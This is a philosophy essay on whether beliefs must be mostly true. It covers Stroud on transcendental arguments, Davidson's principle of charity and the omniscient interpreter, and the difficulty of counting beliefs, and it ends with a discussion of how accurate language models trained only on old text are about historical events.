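Suppose the man who felt pleased and then felt pain is dreaming of a clock tower. In the dream the tower is there while he is pleased and still there when the pain begins, and he uses it to put the two feelings in order. He seems to need only an apparent tower. Kant anticipated something like this objection, and replied in a footnote that we couldn't imagine a thing as outside us unless we already had an outer sense and could distinguish what we receive from what we make up. But the skeptic can make the same substitution again and reply that perhaps the man must believe he receives some of his experiences from outside, whether or not he does.

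Stroud objects to step two, which connects what we think with how things are. He wrote in 1994 that making this connection would require us to cross a "bridge of necessity", which he thought would be a remarkable feat in need of explanation. His objection does not affect step one, which connects thoughts with other thoughts, because he was willing to accept that thinking in certain ways requires us to think in others.

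The objection arises from Brandom's own wording. He writes that a body of representations makes no sense to us "unless we take it that" many, perhaps most, of the endorsed ones are correct. The third premise at the start of this section omits those words. If we restore them, it follows only that we must take most of what the mind endorses to be correct.

That weaker conclusion is close to trivial when it concerns one's own beliefs, since on any theory of content, anyone who has beliefs takes each of them to be true. She may still suspect that a few are mistaken, like an author who stands by every sentence of her book but apologizes in the preface for the errors. The conclusion is more interesting when it concerns other people. If we can credit them with beliefs only by supposing that they are mostly right, an interpreter could never find that someone is mostly wrong, though the skeptic will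 add that the interpreter and the speaker could share the same mistakes.

### Closing the gap with verificationism or idealism

Stroud thought there were only two ways for such arguments to get from what we must believe to what is true, and that either would make them pointless.

Verificationism is the view that a sentence has meaning only if we can find out whether it is true. Stroud found it in the work of P. F. Strawson, the British philosopher who revived transcendental arguments in the 1950s and 1960s. Strawson argued that we think of the world as a single system of objects in space and time, that this requires us to be able to recognize an object as one we have met before, and that objects must therefore go on existing while nobody perceives them. Suppose a woman leaves her umbrella in the hall and finds an umbrella there an hour later. To think it is the same one, she must have some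 test for sameness, such as the broken rib. But a replacement could also pass her test. *Part II Metaphysics*, a lecture handout on the dispute, explains that Stroud thought Strawson needs the extra premise that we know an object continued to exist when our best tests are satisfied. This means that if we can meaningfully think something, we can find out whether it is true. Anyone who accepts the premise has already answered the skeptic without the rest of Strawson's argument.

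Verificationism would also be too weak for step two. It implies that we could find out whether our beliefs are true, not that we have. Alice could have called the bus company, but she was still wrong about the bus.

Idealism closes the gap by denying that the world could differ from how we must think it is. In Kant's version, the objects we can know are appearances, which depend in some way on our minds, and we can't know things as they are in themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* describes this doctrine as fundamental to his critical philosophy. A reader who accepts it may find the Refutation convincing. But a skeptic who was asking about a world that doesn't depend on our minds will think Kant has answered a different question.

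Stroud later added that the argument would create a problem even if it succeeded. In a passage that Pritchard quotes, he argues that if our beliefs could not be mostly false, then their truth, considered all together, would not be independent of our believing them. We would be protected from widespread error only by giving up objectivity.

This last charge overlooks the possibility that truth could be guaranteed because beliefs depend on the world, without the world depending on beliefs. If a person's surroundings help to determine what her beliefs are about, as content externalists think, then her beliefs might have to fit those surroundings to some degree. Davidson and Putnam both argue along these lines. Critics answer that externalism alone would then establish the conclusion, making the transcendental argument redundant. That is a reasonable complaint about transcendental arguments as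 a special method, but it matters less to the question of whether a mind must be mostly right. A true externalist theory that implied this would settle the question, whatever we called the argument.

### Resisting the objection, or settling for less

Some philosophers deny that Stroud has a general objection. Quassim Cassam and Hans-Johann Glock point out that he accepts necessary connections between one way of thinking and another, but never explains why these are easier to establish than connections between thinking and the world. He does owe an explanation, but it doesn't follow that anyone has found a connection of the kind that step two requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that a skeptic who distrusts perception and memory can distrust whatever method we use to discover such connections.

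De Sá Pereira (2022), in *Rejecting the Plea for Modesty*, still defends Kant's argument as a proof about the world. Others give up on proof and argue that what the skeptic doubts is the best explanation of something the skeptic grants. Step two would then be the hypothesis that minds have contents because they are mostly right. It would have to compete with other explanations of content, including Dretske's and Fodor's causal ones, and would no longer show that a mostly mistaken mind is impossible.

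The most common response has been to accept Stroud's point and ask what a conclusion about our beliefs could still achieve. Strawson himself later did this. Drawing on Hume, he suggested that we naturally hold some beliefs so deeply that no argument could shift them, which makes doubts about them idle. On his view, transcendental arguments help to identify those beliefs. His critics replied that a doubt could still be correct even if it is idle.

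Stroud similarly proposed that if we couldn't think at all without certain beliefs, we could never discover that they were false, in ourselves or in anyone else. To do so, we would have to give up believing anything. He admitted that this might not be very reassuring, since such beliefs could still be false.

Robert Stern addresses a less demanding skeptic, one who asks for fallible justification instead of certainty. This skeptic might complain that we believe in other minds only by generalizing from a single case, our own. If a person could not become self-conscious unless other people appeared to her as people, and not as mere bodies, then her belief in other minds would rest on how others appear to her, and the complaint would not apply. The belief could still be false, and some of Stern's critics think he has avoided the hardest part of the skeptic's challenge.

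These modest replies may help someone who worries about whether our beliefs are reasonable, but they don't support the mostly-correct claim, which is about what representing is. Even if we can't help regarding ourselves as mostly right, or are entitled to do so, it could still be true that a creature can represent a great deal and get most of it wrong.

Pritchard defends a different modest reply to the skeptic, which he finds in Davidson's later writings. He observes that nobody actually holds this kind of skepticism, and that the skeptic's case assumes beliefs can have definite contents and be massively false. He argues that a philosopher with good independent reasons for a theory of content that rules this out can decline to take up the skeptic's problem. Pritchard accepts that this reply will not persuade anyone who rejects the theory. He is right that the skeptic must defend the assumption.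 But showing that an assumption is contentious doesn't show that it is false, and Dretske and Fodor did not develop their theories to support skepticism.

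## Davidson's argument that beliefs must be mostly true

Davidson reached his theory of content by asking how someone could work out what a speaker means and believes using only her behavior and surroundings. He called this task radical interpretation. It mattered to him because he held that a fully informed interpreter could discover everything a speaker means or believes. If he was right, we can learn something about what it takes to have beliefs by asking what an interpreter must assume in order to understand a speaker.

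### Interpreting from scratch

The idea comes from Quine, who imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and a woman says "Gavagai!" Quine's linguist looks for an English sentence to match hers. Davidson's interpreter wants to know what would make her sentence true, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out his reasoning in three stages:

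1. The woman holds "Gavagai!" true at noon on Saturday, when she can see a rabbit.
2. Speakers of her language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit.
3. "Gavagai!" is true, when someone says it, if and only if that person can see a rabbit at the time.

The interpreter's only evidence is which sentences people accept, and he can often tell that someone accepts a sentence before he knows what it means. To infer what makes the sentence true, he has to assume that the speakers aren't all mistaken. If people say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears, the sentence might still mean that a fox is nearby, because they might mistake every rabbit for a fox.

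Whether the woman accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what she believes. The interpreter could work out either one from the other, but he starts out knowing neither.

Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take the speaker to be largely right and largely consistent. The interpreter assumes that she believes roughly what he would believe in her place, especially about things in plain view, and uses that assumption to work out what her words mean. Davidson later called the assumption that she is right correspondence, and the assumption that she is consistent coherence. He thought that if her behavior showed no consistent pattern at all, there would be nothing to interpret, so he didn't intend either assumption as a kindness or as a guess about how clever she is.

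An interpreter must also be able to understand sentences he has never heard. Davidson met this requirement by borrowing the logician Alfred Tarski's method for defining truth in formal languages. The interpreter writes a finite list of axioms about the speaker's words. He then uses them to derive a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*" for each sentence *s* of the speaker's language, where *p* is a sentence in his own language. How he interprets one word therefore affects how he interprets every sentence that contains it.

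### A choice between two translations

Suppose a woman lives with one dog and one cat, and an interpreter has heard her use five short sentences. He is confident that "ta" means "is asleep", "su" means "is eating" and "wen" means "is outside". He is less sure about the two nouns. In his first translation, "lom" means the dog and "miv" means the cat, and in his second the meanings are swapped.

| She holds true | What is happening | First translation | Second translation |
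|---|---|---|---|
| "Lom ta" | The dog is asleep and the cat is washing itself | The dog is asleep: true | The cat is asleep: false |
| "Miv su" | The cat is eating and the dog is watching it | The cat is eating: true | The dog is eating: false |
| "Lom su" | The dog is eating and the cat is asleep | The dog is eating: true | The cat is eating: false |
| "Miv ta" | Both animals are asleep | The cat is asleep: true | The dog is asleep: true |
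| "Lom wen" | At dusk, the cat is outside and the dog is indoors | The dog is outside: false | The cat is outside: true |

Both translations fit everything she said, as long as nothing limits the beliefs we may attribute to her. On the first, she mistook the cat for the dog at dusk, while on the second, she was right at dusk but confused the animals three times in daylight, at close range. By the principle of charity, we should prefer the first, because it makes four of the five sentences true instead of two, and because poor light explains her one mistake.

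The interpreter can also use the first translation to predict which sentences the speaker will accept. It includes the axioms that "miv" refers to the cat and that "wen" applies to whatever is outside, which together imply that "Miv wen" is true if and only if the cat is outside. He has never heard her say this sentence, but he can expect her to accept it when she sees the cat on the garden wall at noon. If she does, anyone who prefers the second translation has to attribute yet another mistake to her.

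Davidson let interpreters attribute errors that they can explain, so charity isn't simply a matter of counting truths. If "wen" meant "shares a house with an animal that is outside", all five sentences would be true. But dusk is a good explanation for her error, so the interpreter has no reason to prefer this odd meaning. No amount of evidence could rule out some other translations. "Lom" could mean "the undetached parts of the dog", for example, and her sentences would be true at exactly the same times. Davidson accepted that interpretation is indeterminate in this way and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, thought it no more troubling than having both Fahrenheit and Celsius. Because the choice between such translations doesn't affect when she is right, it makes no difference to how much error is possible.

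So far, charity is only a method of interpretation. As Pritchard notes, a skeptic can agree that nobody could interpret the woman without it and still hold that her beliefs might be mostly false.

### From finding beliefs true to their being true

Davidson tried to go further in two essays, "The Method of Truth in Metaphysics" (1977) and "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983). Taken together, they suggest the following argument:

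1. A speaker has a belief if and only if a fully informed interpreter, starting from scratch, would conclude that she has it.
2. An interpreter can credit a speaker with beliefs only if he finds most of them true.
3. So, for anyone who has beliefs, an interpreter would find most of them true.
4. If an interpreter would find most of a speaker's beliefs true, most of them are true.
5. So most of the beliefs of anyone who has beliefs are true.

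Davidson's opening premise is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if it is well interpreted as having them. The premise requires that radical interpretation be possible, but Ludwig discusses an argument that it is impossible. If that argument were sound, the premise would imply that nobody believes anything, and rejecting the premise would be more sensible than accepting that conclusion.

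Davidson's support for the second premise starts with perception. An interpreter who says that the woman believes the dog is asleep, on the grounds that the sleeping dog caused her to say so, must also think that the dog is asleep. Reynolds (1993), in *Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters*, spells out this reasoning and asks why it should extend to beliefs that perception doesn't cause directly. Davidson answers that someone can be wrong about a subject only against a background of true beliefs about it. To credit someone with the belief that a cloud is passing before the sun, he wrote, we must suppose that she has many other beliefs that make it a belief about clouds and the sun.

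Someone who knew no astronomy might believe that the sun is a god and that clouds are his breath. Reynolds points out that she would still know that clouds bring rain and shade, that the sun gives light and heat, that nobody can hit either with a stone, and that clouds change shape more than the sun does. Her beliefs about clouds could be massively false only if she denied truisms like these. If she also denied that clouds appear in the sky, it would be hard to see why any of her beliefs should count as being about clouds.

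This is persuasive about what it takes to have a subject in mind, but a few true beliefs about a subject can be enough for someone to hold many false ones about it, as they were for the new postman. Reynolds takes the second premise to require broad agreement on many of the important topics, and doesn't claim that true beliefs outnumber false ones.

Reynolds also notices that the evidence supports the truth only of perceptual beliefs and the background they depend on. A creature with senses like ours might also acquire false mathematical beliefs so quickly that they soon made up most of what it believed. He thinks this doesn't help the skeptic, who uses stories about deceiving demons mainly to challenge perceptual beliefs. That is a fair answer to that skeptic, but the restriction to perceptual beliefs limits what the argument can prove, because a society could be right about its tables and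 goats and wrong about medicine, history and the heavens.

### Agreement without truth

Critics have attacked the fourth premise most. Suppose the woman's dog is tiny and looks like a cat, her cat is enormous and looks like a dog, and both animals fool the interpreter. He will adopt the second translation because he thinks it makes four of her five sentences true. When she says "Lom ta", he will conclude that she believes the cat is asleep, and he will agree with her, although the sleeping animal is the dog. He has followed the rule of charity and found agreement, but the belief he thinks they share is false.

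Thorpe (2017), in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, illustrates the shared-error objection with two brains in vats, wired together so that they have the same hallucination. Each brain takes the other to believe that it has hands and that the sun is shining, and each agrees with the other. The brains seem to meet every condition on interpretation, yet nearly everything they agree on seems to be false.

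The objection applies Stroud's general complaint about transcendental arguments to Davidson. In *Davidson's Epistemology*, Sosa (2003) reports that Stroud separated two claims that Davidson tended to conflate. The first is that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. The second, weaker claim is that no interpreter could correctly interpret someone as having beliefs that the interpreter considers mostly false. Stroud thought that the rules of interpretation establish the weaker claim and that Davidson needs nothing stronger.

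Stroud compared a person who wonders whether all her beliefs are false with someone who says "I believe that it is raining, and it is not raining". The speaker's statement could be true, but she can't consistently believe it. Similarly, he argued, we will find most of the particular beliefs we attribute to people true, so we can't consistently believe that they are mostly false. We can therefore dismiss that possibility at the outset, without having to prove that it isn't the case.

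Sosa agrees that the two claims are distinct, but he doesn't think the weaker one blocks the skeptic. He imagines listing the numbers 2, 5, 7, 3 and 8. None of these numbers could have been greater than ten, yet he could have listed a number greater than ten. So even if a person couldn't coherently suppose that any particular belief of hers might be false, she could still suppose that she might be massively wrong. Sosa seems right about this, because the skeptic only asks what rules out the possibility that a person's beliefs are mostly false, and she can take that question seriously without believing that they are.

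Thorpe defends the stronger claim by arguing that critics have misunderstood what counts as correct interpretation. For Davidson, an interpretation has to explain what a person does in her actual surroundings. To explain why a man flipped a light switch, we have to explain how his hand came to move a real switch, not just why his hand moved. Similarly, an interpreter of speech has to explain why the sleeping dog prompts the woman to say "Lom ta". If he thinks the cat prompts it, he has misidentified what he was supposed to explain. Thorpe compares him to someone who tries to explain yesterday's events but has false beliefs about what happened. Even if that person's explanation were otherwise good, it would not be an explanation of yesterday's events.

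On this reading, an interpreter uses his own opinions because he has nothing else, but he succeeds only if those opinions are true. Thorpe adds that agreement alone could not be enough. If it were, the fooled interpreter and a well-informed one would both be correct, and the woman would both believe and not believe that the cat is asleep.

This repairs the step from "found true" to "true", but it relies more heavily on interpretationism. The interpreter whose conclusions settle what the woman believes must now know what causes her words and assign meanings accordingly. A critic can ask why the interpreter shouldn't assign meanings by how things seem to her instead. Thorpe answers that an interpreter can observe a cat but cannot observe that there seems to her to be a cat, at least until he has interpreted her. Anyone who thinks experience helps determine content will reply that a person's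 beliefs may depend on more than an outsider can observe. Thorpe doesn't try to settle this, since he aims to show that the conclusion follows from Davidson's theory, not that the theory is true.

### The omniscient interpreter

Many readers think Davidson had a different reply to the shared-error objection. In both essays, he asks us to imagine an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what would cause a speaker to accept any sentence of her language. This omniscient interpreter uses the same method as the rest of us, so he finds that he and the speaker largely agree. Since all the interpreter's beliefs are true, whatever they agree about is true, so the speaker must be mostly right.

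Few of Davidson's arguments have drawn more objections than this one. Kirk Ludwig replied in 1992 by imagining an interpreter who is mostly wrong about the world. If interpretation requires agreement, and this interpreter could interpret us, then most of our beliefs are false. To prefer Davidson's version, we would need a reason to think that such an interpreter is impossible, and if we had that reason, we would already have an answer to the skeptic. Michael Williams asked why an omniscient being would need charity, since we use it because we know too little.

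Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in "Davidson's Theism?" (1985) that the argument illegitimately infers how things are from how they would be in a merely possible situation. Even if an omniscient interpreter would find a person mostly right, a world with such an interpreter might be very different from ours, and more of that person's beliefs might be true there. Similarly, an editor may be sure that her newspaper would contain few misprints if a perfect proofreader worked there, but she can't conclude from this that today's edition contains few.

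Reynolds restates the argument to avoid this. The new version starts with any possible world in which someone has beliefs and compares it with a second world. The second world keeps all the facts of the first except those about what people think and mean, so it has the same objects, bodies, brain events and sounds. It also contains an omniscient interpreter who interferes with nothing. He must agree with most of the beliefs he attributes to the person, and since he makes no mistakes, most of her beliefs in that world are true. But her body and surroundings are exactly the same in the original world. If facts of that kind determine what people believe, to the extent that anything does, then her beliefs are mostly true there too.

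Reynolds also answers Bruce Vermazen, who argued in 1983 that an omniscient interpreter conflicts with Davidson's own view that there is no fact of the matter about exactly what anyone believes. Vermazen reasoned that an omniscient being would believe whatever is the case, so the facts would completely settle its beliefs. Reynolds replies that two such beings could attribute exactly the same beliefs about the world to each other even if more than one translation of their words fit all the evidence. Davidson thought beliefs were indeterminate because translation is, and that reason doesn't apply to omniscient beings. The argument also doesn't depend on beliefs being indeterminate.

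Reynolds's version answers Foley and Fumerton, but it doesn't by itself exclude Ludwig's ignorant interpreter, whom we could add to a copied world just as easily. We can exclude him by saying that he can't interpret anyone, because an interpreter has to know what causes people's words and he doesn't. That is Thorpe's point again, and once we accept it, we don't need the omniscient interpreter. Pritchard thinks the argument never needed one. Davidson came to agree, and wrote in 1999 that if his case could be made with an omniscient interpreter, "it can be made without, and better".

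### Other evidence about what a person believes

The argument works only if a belief's causes outweigh everything else that might determine its content. In *Mental Content* (1989), Colin McGinn denies that they do. He suggests that if someone walks in a square path, we can infer from the path's shape that he probably believes he is walking around something square. The biological function of a creature's behavior matters too. If certain movements evolved because they helped the creature's ancestors survive among square objects, then the beliefs behind those movements are about square objects, even if something else now causes those beliefs.

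Reynolds tests this with a thought experiment in which aliens raise people in empty space from the first days after conception. The aliens give each body exactly the light, pressure, food and air that a twin on Earth receives. One woman makes the motions of putting on makeup and driving, though she has no brush and goes nowhere. Her movements, their evolutionary function, her brain states and presumably her experiences all match her twin's. If these determine content, she believes she is driving a car, and she is wrong about nearly everything.

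Reynolds thinks she isn't. He imagines agreeing to spend five minutes in her condition, and suddenly seeming to stand on a city street in the rain. He would make the movements and have the experiences of someone in the rain, but he wouldn't believe that it was raining. He concludes that movements and experiences don't determine what a person believes.

The example shows less than this. Reynolds would not believe it was raining, because he had been warned, but his experience would still present rain. The case shows that a person can refuse to endorse what his experience presents, whereas McGinn's proposal concerns how states get their contents. The woman, unlike Reynolds, has had no warning that could keep her from endorsing what her experience presents. Davidson's side can add that Reynolds's experience presents rain only because real rain once caused experiences like it. McGinn's side can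 reply that the woman's experience has its content only because of what caused experiences like it in her ancestors. The example therefore doesn't settle the dispute, and Davidson's side still needs a reason to put a person's own causal history ahead of her ancestors'.

### Beliefs about what usually causes them

Davidson found that reason in how people acquire their first words. In the simplest cases, a child learns "dog" by hearing it when a dog is in view, and the word is about dogs because dogs prompted it. "We do not first form concepts and then discover what they apply to," he wrote. Interpreters must therefore, in the plainest cases, "take the objects of a belief to be the causes of that belief". This is a requirement rather than an act of generosity, because on his view the causes determine what the belief is about.

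This is a form of content externalism, and it provides an argument against massive error with no mention of omniscience:

- What a person's plainest beliefs are about is whatever systematically causes them.
- These beliefs are therefore true when they arise in the usual way, and they can be false only as exceptions.
- Her other beliefs get their content partly from their connections to the plain ones.
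- Her general picture of her surroundings must therefore be largely right, although any particular belief may be false.

On Davidson's account, the woman's word "lom" is about the dog because the dog regularly prompts her to use it. When the cat prompted it at dusk, she made a mistake because that departed from the pattern. If the cat had prompted it every time, "lom" would have been about the cat. If nothing had regularly prompted it, Davidson would say the word had no content for her to be mistaken about.

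However, a belief has more than one cause. The dog reflects light, the light strikes the woman's eyes, and her brain responds, all before she speaks. If her belief were about the light or the brain activity, it would usually be true, but it would give her no information about dogs.

Davidson's solution was triangulation, which requires two creatures and an object that affects both. Each reacts to the object and to the other's reaction. When the woman says "Lom ta", the interpreter turns toward the stove, and she sees him turn. The light that reaches her eyes never reaches his, and her brain activity affects him only through what she does. If we trace the causes of their reactions outward, the first one they share is the dog, so Davidson concluded that her thought is about the dog.

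This excludes causes that are private to one person, but it still leaves several. The side of the dog that faces them is also a common cause, and so is the neighbor who let the dog in. Reynolds suggests looking at what the speaker does next. A belief about a rabbit leads to behavior directed at the rabbit, not at patterns of light near the eye. Similarly, the woman feeds and calls the dog, not its left side or the neighbor. Causes and behavior together narrow the choice far more than either does alone.

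Davidson also made the much stronger claim that triangulation is necessary for any thought at all. It would follow that someone who had never interacted with another creature could have no thoughts, however skillfully she found food and avoided danger. The case against massive error requires only that the content of plain beliefs depends on their usual causes, which could also be true of a solitary creature.

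### What the causal version assumes

The causal version holds up better than the others because it doesn't equate agreement with truth or depend on an imaginary interpreter. It also withstands the charge that it begs the question. Williams objected that Davidson assumes facts about what causes a speaker's words, the sort of facts a skeptic doubts. Pritchard replies that the argument doesn't require knowing any particular cause. Its premise is that there could be no contentful thoughts without causes of the right kind, and the skeptic grants that we have such thoughts. In the same way, someone can know that every genuine banknote came from a bank without being able to trace any of them.

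A determined skeptic can still withdraw that concession. According to Sosa, Thomas Nagel saw only two ways to escape Davidson's argument: this one and a Platonism that few philosophers today would accept. If thinking about dogs requires a history with dogs, a person who wonders whether she has such a history can also wonder whether she is thinking about dogs, or about anything. Davidson admitted in reply that he was assuming he has the beliefs he has, and that this is not a small assumption. His argument can therefore lead a skeptic from doubting that our beliefs are true to doubting that they have content, a position called semantic skepticism.

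The argument's central assumption is that actual causes determine content. Sosa questions it by distinguishing a disposition from the process that produced it. Someone disposed to think "fire" when, and only when, there is a fire seems to have the concept of fire. She probably acquired the disposition by encountering fires, but she could have been born with it, and an inborn disposition may never have worked properly. Suppose a girl is born ready to think "snake" when she sees a snake, but has only ever seen garden hoses in dim light. If her disposition gives her thoughts their content, she has been wrong every time she thought "snake". Davidson would say that her thoughts aren't about snakes, because hoses usually cause them. But she might drop the thought at once whenever she got a clear look at a hose, and in that case it is more natural to say that she keeps making the same mistake.

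Even if the assumption is granted, Davidson's argument supports a weaker reply to skepticism than the skeptic's opponents might want. Sosa describes a victim whose brain others take control of while he sleeps. His words and thoughts keep the contents they acquired over a normal life, so his beliefs about his surroundings the next morning can be almost entirely false. Being right in general also doesn't give a person grounds for trusting any particular belief. Sosa points out that if it did, it would support the astrologer's beliefs along with the astronomer's.

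In a late reply to the philosopher A. C. Genova, Davidson conceded that the considerations in favor of his externalism seem to depend in part "on a view of the way people are", rather than on reflection alone. If so, the argument is about creatures that learn their first words from the things around them, in the company of others who respond to the same things. It would have to be made again for anything that learned its words differently.

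## What "largely correct" could mean

Davidson concludes that most of a person's beliefs are true, but whether they are depends on which beliefs we count. Suppose a man has ten simple beliefs about the village he left thirty years ago, such as that the mill still runs and that the inn is closed, and four of them are true. Since he believes that the mill runs, he can hardly deny that the mill runs or the inn is closed, so we could credit him with an "or" belief for each of the 45 pairs. An "or" belief is false only if both parts are false, which is the case for 15 pairs, so 30 of these beliefs are true. We could equally credit him with 45 "and" beliefs, but only 6 of those are true, because both parts have to be true.

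| Beliefs counted | True | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten simple beliefs | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| The ten, and every pair joined by "or" | 34 | 55 | 62% |
| The ten, and every pair joined by "and" | 10 | 55 | 18% |
| The ten, and every group of two or more joined by "or" | 960 | 1,023 | 94% |
| The ten, and every group of two or more joined by "and" | 15 | 1,023 | 1% |

Including both kinds of pair gives 40 true beliefs out of 100, the same share we started with. But this count leaves out sentences like "if the mill runs, the inn is closed", to which the man is also committed. On the logician's reading, such a sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. That makes 66 of the 90 possible ones true, and adding them brings the total to 106 out of 190, or 56 percent, although he is no better informed about his village than before.

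Davidson knew about this problem. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", he conceded that there is probably no useful way to count beliefs, and so no clear meaning to the idea that most of them are true. He offered that idea only as a hint at his position. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he had already noted that there are infinitely many sentences, so it is better to speak of optimizing agreement than of maximizing it.

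Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, explains why counting beliefs more carefully wouldn't help. Someone who believes that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to John's having fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on. If John really has two dogs, the original belief is false, but all the others are true. One false belief therefore commits the believer to endless truths. It also commits them to endless falsehoods, since it can be joined by "and" to anything else they believe. Because both lists are endless, we can't calculate what share of the person's beliefs is true.

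### Simple beliefs, weights and near misses

Even if we count only simple beliefs, the number of mistakes depends on the vocabulary, because the vocabulary determines which beliefs are simple. The philosopher David Miller showed this in the 1970s with an example about the weather. On a day that is hot, rainy and windy, a woman in a cellar believes that it is cold, rainy and windy, so she is wrong on one point out of three. Another language could keep our word "hot" but replace "rainy" and "windy" with two other words. It calls a day "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Its speakers can describe exactly the same weather as we can. In their terms, the day is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and the woman believes that it is none of these, so she is wrong on all three points. A man who thinks it is cold, dry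 and still makes three mistakes in our language but only one in theirs.

The natural reply is that "hot" and "rainy" describe real features of the weather, while "Minnesotan" is contrived. That seems right, but then we can't say how accurate anyone is until we can tell real features from contrived ones.

Jackman weighs a person's commitments instead of counting them. One commitment outweighs another if the person would keep it and drop the other on learning that one of them may be false. "John has exactly three dogs" then weighs as much as all its consequences combined. Weighing also helps with an objection Jackman discusses. Suppose a pedestrian feels drops from an air conditioner and says "It is raining." An interpreter who simply counted truths would have a reason to interpret "rain" as including the drips. But if the pedestrian looked up, he would take back his statement rather than give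 up his belief that rain falls from clouds, so there is good reason to treat the statement as a mistake.

The weights of a person's beliefs needn't form a consistent order, as Jackman admits, because someone might keep A over B, B over C and C over A. People can also be deeply attached to errors, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to answer a skeptic. A fifteenth-century astronomer would have doubted many of his sightings before doubting that the Earth stands still. If we weigh his beliefs by how firmly he held them, this one mistake could count for more than hundreds of accurate observations.

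Quine advised translators to "save the obvious", which Jackman distinguishes from charity. A translator should turn sentences that are obvious to the speakers into true sentences of his own language. But Quine called a sentence obvious if nearly everyone would assent to it without hesitation, and in 1400 nearly everyone in Europe would have assented to "The Earth stands still." It is safer to include only beliefs about what a person can observe at the time, such as that it is raining. Davidson leaned the same way, since he thought disagreement about theory easier to tolerate than disagreement about what is plain to see. His causal argument also supports beliefs about observable things best.

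We might instead give partial credit for near misses. Someone who believes that a town is 30 miles away when it is 31 is wrong, but much less wrong than someone who believes it is 300. Karl Popper proposed in 1963 that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences and no more false ones, or fewer false consequences and no fewer true ones. Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved in 1974 that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other false theory. A false theory that gains a truth also gains a new falsehood, namely that truth joined by "and" to one of its old errors. Later definitions instead measure how similar the world is to what the theory describes. They fit our judgment about the town, but Miller's weather example is a problem for them too, because how similar two days are depends on which features we compare.

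### Maximizing truth, reasonableness or knowledge

Even if we could measure truth, an interpreter might be wrong to maximize it. In 1973 the American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed replacing the principle of charity with a principle of humanity. Under this principle, we interpret a person so that the relations among her beliefs, her desires and the world are as similar to our own as possible. Following Simon Blackburn, Byrne describes the contrast in *Interpretivism* as one between maximizing intelligibility and maximizing truth.

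Grandy's example is a guest who has just arrived at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him isn't a philosopher, and his martini glass contains water. The only man drinking a martini is in the garden, out of the guest's sight, and he happens to be a philosopher. An interpreter who wants the guest to be right will take him to be talking about the man in the garden. Grandy thought it better to attribute to the guest a mistake we can explain than a true belief we can't explain.

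David Lewis reached a similar view in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked what Karl believes. Byrne points out that Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs, not how anyone could discover them. Lewis's principle of charity credits Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, but allows for errors that his evidence and training would explain. This is close to the principle of humanity, because what Karl ought to believe depends on the life he has led.

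Timothy Williamson argued in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that an interpreter should maximize the knowledge they attribute to a speaker. Grandy's guest couldn't have known anything about the man in the garden just by looking at the man in front of him, so Williamson's principle gives no reason to think the guest was talking about the man in the garden.

The three approaches give the same result for most ordinary speakers, including well-informed people of earlier centuries. A London physician in 1850 might believe that "miasma", or bad air, spreads cholera. He knows how cholera looks and how quickly it can kill, so on any of these views he has many true beliefs about it. An interpreter who maximizes truth might take "miasma" to refer to the bacteria that cause cholera, which would make the physician's theory true. But he also believes that miasma smells and that people breathe it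 in, which would be false of the bacteria. It is simpler to say that he was wrong but had good reasons for his mistake, which is also how we would interpret him under the principle of humanity.

To judge whether an old mistake was reasonable, an interpreter has to know what evidence people had at the time. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines language models playing characters such as Charles Darwin. It includes instructions for writing 120 statements that science now rejects but people would have believed around 1882. The suggested subjects include miasma and phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. But most chemists had given up phlogiston by about 1800, so a man who still believed in it in 1882 would be harder to excuse than the physician.

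The approaches lead to different interpretations of a person who is systematically deceived. Suppose a man grows up in a sealed town where conspirators supply all the newspapers, history books and letters. He believes that a king rules the country and that his brother Thomas, a sailor with a red beard, writes to him every month. There is no king, and a clerk writes the letters. By coincidence, almost everything in them is true of a sailor in Norway whom neither the clerk nor the man has heard of. If we maximize truth by counting true beliefs, we have some reason to say that the man's beliefs are about the Norwegian. That conclusion is hard to accept. Maximizing knowledge avoids it, because a coincidence gives the man no knowledge of anyone in Norway. The principle of humanity also avoids it, since it lets us say that he has thousands of false beliefs about his brother and his country, each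 reasonable given what he has read.

### Models trained only on old text

To apply humanity, we need to know what evidence a person had, and nobody can list everything a physician in 1850 had seen and read. Researchers can come much closer to such a list for a language model trained only on text from before a fixed date. Several teams released such models in 2025 and 2026. The largest described here is Talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller one, TypewriterLM, trained on text published up to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918 and also describes the Ranke-4B models, whose cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model for classical Chinese.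 Whether these models believe anything is disputed, but we can ask how accurate their answers would be as beliefs.

Luo and colleagues tested several of the models on 1,744 historical events. They described each event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. Another language model, Google's Gemini, graded the answers by two rules. The strict rule required the right year and some correct information that wasn't already in the question, while the relaxed rule required only the information. Talkie was right about 34.5 percent of the 719 events before its cutoff by the strict rule, and 53.3 percent by the relaxed one. So the same answers make Talkie mostly wrong or mostly right, depending on whether the year has to be correct.

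If the events after 1930 were included, Talkie would score below a quarter even under the relaxed rule. But a model with no view about the moon landing isn't wrong about it, any more than Kant was. Only an answer the model endorses could count as an error, and a chatbot that makes up an answer on request may not endorse it.

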